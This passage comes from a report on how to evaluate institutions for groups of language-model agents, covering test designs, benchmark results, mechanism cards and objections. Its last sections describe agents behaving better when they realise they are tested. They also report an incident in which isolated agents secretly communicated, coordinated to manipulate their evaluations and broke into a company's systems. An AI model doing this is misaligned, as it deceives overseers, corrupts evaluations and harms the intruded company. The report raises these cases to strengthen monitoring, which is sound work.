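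2. Fix the goals and the task, so that agents face the same choices in every condition.
3. Change one rule.
4. Run each condition many times, because a language model may choose differently each time.
5. Repeat the comparison in other situations and with other populations.
6. Add a broken-signal control, which keeps the procedure but removes the information.
7. Add a comparison in which agents get as much computing as the institution uses, but no institution.

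The first three steps follow *Institutional Red-Teaming*. Chen lists other rules, besides those about who bears a loss, that researchers could test in the same way, such as who may talk to whom, how agents delegate work and how they vote. Chen also holds fixed what the agents can observe, which isn't possible when testing monitoring or reputation because they work by changing it. In those tests, the evaluator treats the new information as part of the rule and keeps everything else the same.

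The comparison with equal computing matters because institutions often use extra model calls, for instance to run an inspector, and agents might do just as well if they used those calls to think again. Several of Han's experiments gave agents without the institution the same number of calls to use for repeated attempts, voting or debate. Han points out that equal calls don't mean equal text, time or cost. If the institution's calls average 2,000 words and the other agents' calls average 500, the institution processes four times as much text.

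Evaluators should also reword the agents' instructions to check whether the result holds. Chen did this with GPT-5.1 under the rule that eliminates the poorest agent. Groups lost their poorest agent in 87 per cent of games when the prompt told agents to become the richest, and in 68 per cent when it gave them a cooperative goal. The competitive goal therefore accounts for some of the exploitation, but not most of it.

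### A test plan for a sanctioning rule

Suppose a platform wants to test a fine for free-riding in the four-player public goods game. The rule requires each agent to contribute all 20 points. Every round, a language-model inspector checks two of the four agents at random, and any agent it flags loses 40 points. In tests on known cases, the inspector flagged 80 per cent of violators and 10 per cent of compliant agents.

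Breaking the rule raises an agent's expected fine by 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.1) × 40 = 14 points, which is more than the 12 it gains by keeping everything. If all the agents comply, each loses an average of 2 points per round to wrongful fines and ends with 30. That is 0.83 on the net-welfare scale, before subtracting the inspector's costs. The evaluator should record this prediction before the test begins.

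The test has five conditions:

| Condition | What agents read | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Base game | Nothing about a rule | No inspections or fines |
| Written rule | Everyone must contribute 20 points | No inspections or fines |
| Enforced rule | The rule, the inspections and the fines | The inspector's verdicts decide who pays |
| Broken signal | The same as under the enforced rule | The same number of fines, but on agents chosen at random |
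| Extra computing | Nothing about a rule | Two agents per round reconsider their contributions |

In the broken-signal condition, the software copies the number of fines in each round from a matching run under the enforced rule. Both groups lose the same number of points to fines, so any difference in their net welfare comes from contributions. Since both groups read the same instructions, they may behave alike at first. The evaluator should look especially at later rounds, when agents have had time to notice that contributing doesn't protect them from fines.

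The plan also varies three features that affected how well punishment worked in the experiments by Alsobay and colleagues: whether players can chat, whether points start with the player or in the pot, and whether the game lasts 10 or 30 rounds. This gives eight situations. There are six populations, four in which every agent runs on the same model and two that mix models. The total is

5 conditions × 8 situations × 6 populations = 240 cells.

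At 20 runs per cell, the evaluator needs 4,800 games, about a seventh of the number Chen ran. These games would take roughly half a million model calls, not counting chat. The evaluator should first run a small pilot to check that some agents free-ride when nothing stops them, since otherwise the fine would have no free-riding to deter.

With twenty runs, an evaluator can detect only large effects in a single cell. If net welfare has a standard deviation of 0.2 between runs, the 95 per cent interval for the difference between two conditions is about ±0.12. Combining the eight situations narrows it to ±0.04 for each population. Matching runs can also share random draws, such as which agents the inspector checks, and this may narrow it further. To learn how a seventh population would respond, the evaluator needs to test more populations, because more runs with the same six would reveal little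 about that.

The public goods game has no third parties, so testing whether an institution harms them requires a different setting, such as a market with buyers.

### Testing with unfamiliar agents

An institution also has to work with agents that its designers have never seen. Researchers could test this by adapting two evaluations of how well agents cope with unfamiliar partners.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) tests agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. Melting Pot separates the setting and its rules, called the substrate, from the other agents in it, called the background population. In one substrate, players earn rewards by harvesting berries, but the berries grow poorly if nobody cleans the river. Agents can practise in the substrate, but they meet the background population only in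 the test. The paper combines substrates with different populations to create more than 80 test scenarios.

The tests come in three forms:

- In resident mode, the agents under test are the majority, which shows whether their cooperation withstands a few strangers.
- In visitor mode, they are the minority and may have to adapt to the conventions of the others.
- In universalisation mode, every player is a copy of the same agent, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

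Good results among familiar partners can be misleading. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer of self-driving cars that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority. They also found that agents trained to maximise the group's reward often coped less well with new social situations than agents trained to maximise their own reward.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest that applied this approach to language models at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference. All 25 teams had to use Gemma 2 9B, a small model now several generations old, so they competed on the code they wrote around it. Their agents haggled over the price of fruit, decided whether to join a strike and negotiated an alliance between two villages.

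The teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested them on 14 hidden ones with unfamiliar partners. The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible score in a scenario and 1 the highest. Several participants said their agents had done much better on the public scenarios, which suggests the teams had fitted their agents too closely to them. Designers could also fit an institution too closely to the scenarios they use to develop it.

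Both evaluations score agents. To score institutions, an evaluator would have to make four changes:

- Designers submit a rule instead of an agent.
- The hidden test cases include whole populations as well as games.
- The score counts everyone whom the rule affects. Melting Pot's main score counts only the agents under test, and treats effects on the background population as secondary.
- The evaluator compares each group with the same group playing without the rule.

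Testing an institution requires comparing the same group with and without it, because populations start from different levels of welfare. Suppose one rule raises net welfare from 0.1 to 0.5 in one population, and another raises it from 0.7 to 0.8 in a different one. Ranking the rules by final welfare would put the second ahead, although it raised welfare by much less.

The three modes would still be useful. A few exploitative newcomers would test whether the institution protects its members, and a majority of newcomers would test whether it survives rapid turnover. A group of identical agents would show what happens if every user chooses the same model.

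### Two proposed research programmes

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a paper for an ICML 2026 workshop, argues that researchers should evaluate the "model-in-institution" rather than only each model on its own, because agents that are well aligned individually can still do harm as a group. The paper proposes varying six factors: the model family, the task, the structure of the shared resource, the make-up of the group, how the institution enforces its rules, and how agents can repair damage.

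Three values for each factor would give 729 combinations, or 14,580 games at 20 runs each. The researchers acknowledge on their poster that evaluating groups quickly becomes complex and costly. Testing only a sample of the combinations, as Alsobay and colleagues did, would cost less and could be enough if most effects don't depend on many factors at once.

Törnberg proposes running matched populations of AI agents, with the same models, tasks and resources, under different rules. He draws seven principles from research on human institutions, but treats them as hypotheses because AI agents may respond differently from people. His main example is research by AI agents, where reviewing papers is a public good. Every author relies on reviews, but each may gain more by writing another paper.

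| Principle | What a journal for AI agents could try | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal contributions | Require authors to review others' work | Superficial reviews |
| Accountable authority | Appoint editors on their record and allow appeals | Established editors accumulate power |
| Separate functions | Judge whether a finding is sound separately from its importance | Poorer coordination |
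| Independent perspectives | Use reviewers from different operators and model families | Reviewers share too little information |
| Criticism and correction | Reward replications and challenges | Too many unproductive disputes |
| Human direction | Let people set goals and agents choose methods | Agents miss unexpected discoveries |
| Adaptation | Compare rules and revise them | Agents find informal ways around the rules |

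Törnberg suggests testing the first principle by comparing compulsory reviewing with voluntary reviewing. In the compulsory system, operators earn credits by reviewing and spend them on submissions. If each paper needs three reviews, an operator who submits ten papers must provide 30 reviews. Researchers could insert known errors into some papers and count how many the reviewers find. They could also test compulsory reviewing with and without a second rule, under which other agents assess the reviews, to see whether the two rules work better together.

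Törnberg has built a journal for AI agents, MoltJournal, that puts the first five principles into practice. It publishes each version of its rules in machine-readable form and keeps a public log of what agents do, so researchers can check which rules were in force when an agent acted. He presents it as an illustration and reports no experimental results from it. He designed and operates the journal, and declares his interest in its success.

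Operators choose whether to join a live journal, so its population of agents may not match another journal's. If MoltJournal's reviewers found more errors than another journal's, the cause might be better rules or better agents. To separate the two, MoltJournal would have to assign operators at random to different versions of its rules.

### How to test a general theory

Experiments like these could also test whether a proposed theory is general. Researchers would register its forecasts for mechanisms, games and populations that were not used to develop it, run the experiments, and compare its errors with those of a simple baseline, such as predicting that every institution will have the average effect found so far.

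Suppose researchers can test six mechanisms in five games with seven populations, which makes 210 combinations. They set aside two mechanisms, two games and two populations, and fit their model to the remaining 60 combinations. The other 150 provide tests of increasing difficulty:

| What is new to the model | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Only the population | 24 |
| Only the mechanism | 30 |
| Only the game | 40 |
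| Two of these | 48 |
| All three | 8 |

The eight combinations in which everything is new come closest to testing whether a theory is general, but eight are too few for a precise result. Researchers can repeat the exercise with different items set aside, but they would already know some of the results, so only forecasts for new experiments rule out hindsight.

One way to score the forecasts is

1 − (the theory's average squared error / the baseline's average squared error).

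A theory that does no better than the baseline scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. In the punishment study, the best model's typical error was 4.5 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for the baseline, which assumed the same average effect everywhere. The model's score is 1 − 4.5²/6.8², or 0.56. But this test was easier because the mechanism and the kind of participant were not new to the model.

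A designer also needs to know whether an institution is likely to help. The theory should therefore give a probability that each institution will raise net welfare. Researchers can score that probability by its squared distance from the result (1 if the institution helps, 0 if not). If institutions help in 60 per cent of cases, always predicting 60 per cent gives an average squared error of 0.24, so a useful theory needs a lower error than that.

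If the forecasts depend on how each group does without the institution, as in the punishment study, researchers can run the base games first, register the forecasts, and only then introduce the institution.

To forecast the effects of an unfamiliar mechanism, we need to describe it in terms that also apply to familiar ones. Chen describes each rule by how much it concentrates the loss on one agent, whether it identifies that agent by its position in the group, and whether the loss falls on richer or poorer agents. The rule that eliminates the poorest agent and the rule that eliminates the richest differ only in who bears the loss. A theory could use the same terms to forecast the effects of a rule that divides the loss between the two richest agents. It would also have to describe the population, because the safest rule differs between models. Contracts and reputation systems would need further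 terms, such as what information they reveal and whether software enforces them.

The Concordia contest offers a modest precedent for labelling scenarios in advance. Before it began, the organisers labelled each type of scenario with the skills they expected it to require, such as persuasion or negotiation. Models that used these labels, along with the setting and the agent's role, predicted scores better than guessing the same score every time. The predictions were about agents, not institutions, but they show that labels written in advance can be informative.

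### Mechanism cards and certificates

AI companies often publish model cards, which summarise what a model is for, how they tested it and where it falls short. Tewolde proposes mechanism cards that would do the same for institutions. For the contracts that Tewolde and colleagues tested, a card might look like this:

| Part of the card | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Software that records agreements and enforces payments |
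| Formal guarantee | Agents can sustain an outcome in equilibrium if all of them prefer it to an equilibrium of the base game |
| Implementation | Agents propose contracts and vote; the winner takes effect only if everyone signs |
| Performance | Average of 0.80 in four social dilemmas with six models, compared with 0.07 without a mechanism |
| Observed failures | In the public goods game, one model earned less on average than if nobody had cooperated |

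The implementation entry identifies which version of the mechanism the results apply to. A card also lets designers rule out mechanisms they can't use, for instance because their platform can't collect payments.

Chen's certificates are narrower. Each applies to one context and one population and is written Φ(*c*, *P*), where *c* is the context, *P* the population and Φ the set of rules that passed. The evaluator begins by measuring the context. In the earlier example, where agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and the target is 10, the group needs 83 per cent of its resources to reach the target, and no agent can reach it alone.

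The evaluator then runs each candidate rule with the models that the platform will use, and measures how often the group collapses and how often it sacrifices a member it could have saved. A rule fails if either rate exceeds a limit set in advance. The certificate for the remaining rules lists the known risks and what the operator must monitor, such as whether losses keep falling on the same kind of agent. The operator must repeat the tests after any change to the model, the prompt, the rule or the way the system organises the agents.

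Chen leaves the limits to whoever runs the system, but they determine how many trials a certificate needs. If the limit is a 5 per cent failure rate, six games without a failure are not enough, because that result would occur about 12 per cent of the time even if the true rate were 30 per cent (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 5 per cent, the evaluator needs 59 games without a failure. For a limit of 1 per cent, the evaluator needs 299. Chen's benchmark used only four to six games per cell, which is reasonable for finding patterns across many contexts but too few to certify a rule for one of them.

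### Objections and replies

Language models' training data contains many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, so a model may repeat a textbook answer instead of responding to the situation described in the prompt. Neutral names for the actions make this less likely, but a model may still recognise the payoffs. Comparing the results with a base game doesn't solve the problem, because a model may give the textbook answer, which is to defect, only in the base game. The institution would then look more useful than it would be on a real platform. An evaluator can present the same payoffs in several unfamiliar stories and vary the payoffs. If the institution's effect stays roughly the same, recognition probably isn't causing it.

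Another objection is that small simulations may not predict what happens in deployment, where agents can use tools, make side agreements and take actions that no experimenter thought to include. Chen accepts this and claims only that the procedure carries over, so each operator has to repeat it in a trial version of its own system. Tewolde plans to study richer settings, including markets and games in which agents see only part of the situation. A platform could then introduce the rule in some randomly chosen markets and compare them with the rest. Even this comparison can overstate the benefit if agents barred from cheating in one market move to another.

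Results also go out of date as developers release new models. How much this matters may depend on whether the institution's ranking changes or only the size of its effect. In Chen's data, the five rules ranked the same for safety with Claude 3.5 Haiku and the later Claude Haiku 4.5. But fatality under the least safe rule rose from 19 to 46 per cent, so a certificate based on the older model could have been badly wrong. One pair of models can't show how stable rankings usually are.

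The obvious reply is to retest regularly, which takes less work than starting again. In the test plan above, adding a population that runs on one new model takes 40 cells, or 800 games. If researchers register forecasts for each new model before testing it, the retests also show whether their theory is improving.

The hardest problem is that agents may learn about the test. Future models may have read published test cases during training, so evaluators need to keep some cases hidden and write new ones. A model may also realise it is being tested and behave better as a result. An evaluator can tell some groups that they are in a test and others that they are in real use, then compare how they behave. A difference would be a warning, but finding none would prove little, because the models may not believe what they are told.

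Agents may even attack the test. Törnberg describes an OpenAI incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation during cybersecurity tests but found an unauthorised way to communicate. They organised efforts to manipulate their evaluations, and about 700 took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation worked. Evaluators therefore have to monitor the testing system as well as the game, and record any attempt to influence the score as a separate result. After deployment, a platform can also vary how often it makes unannounced inspections and check whether agents behave worse when inspections are rare.
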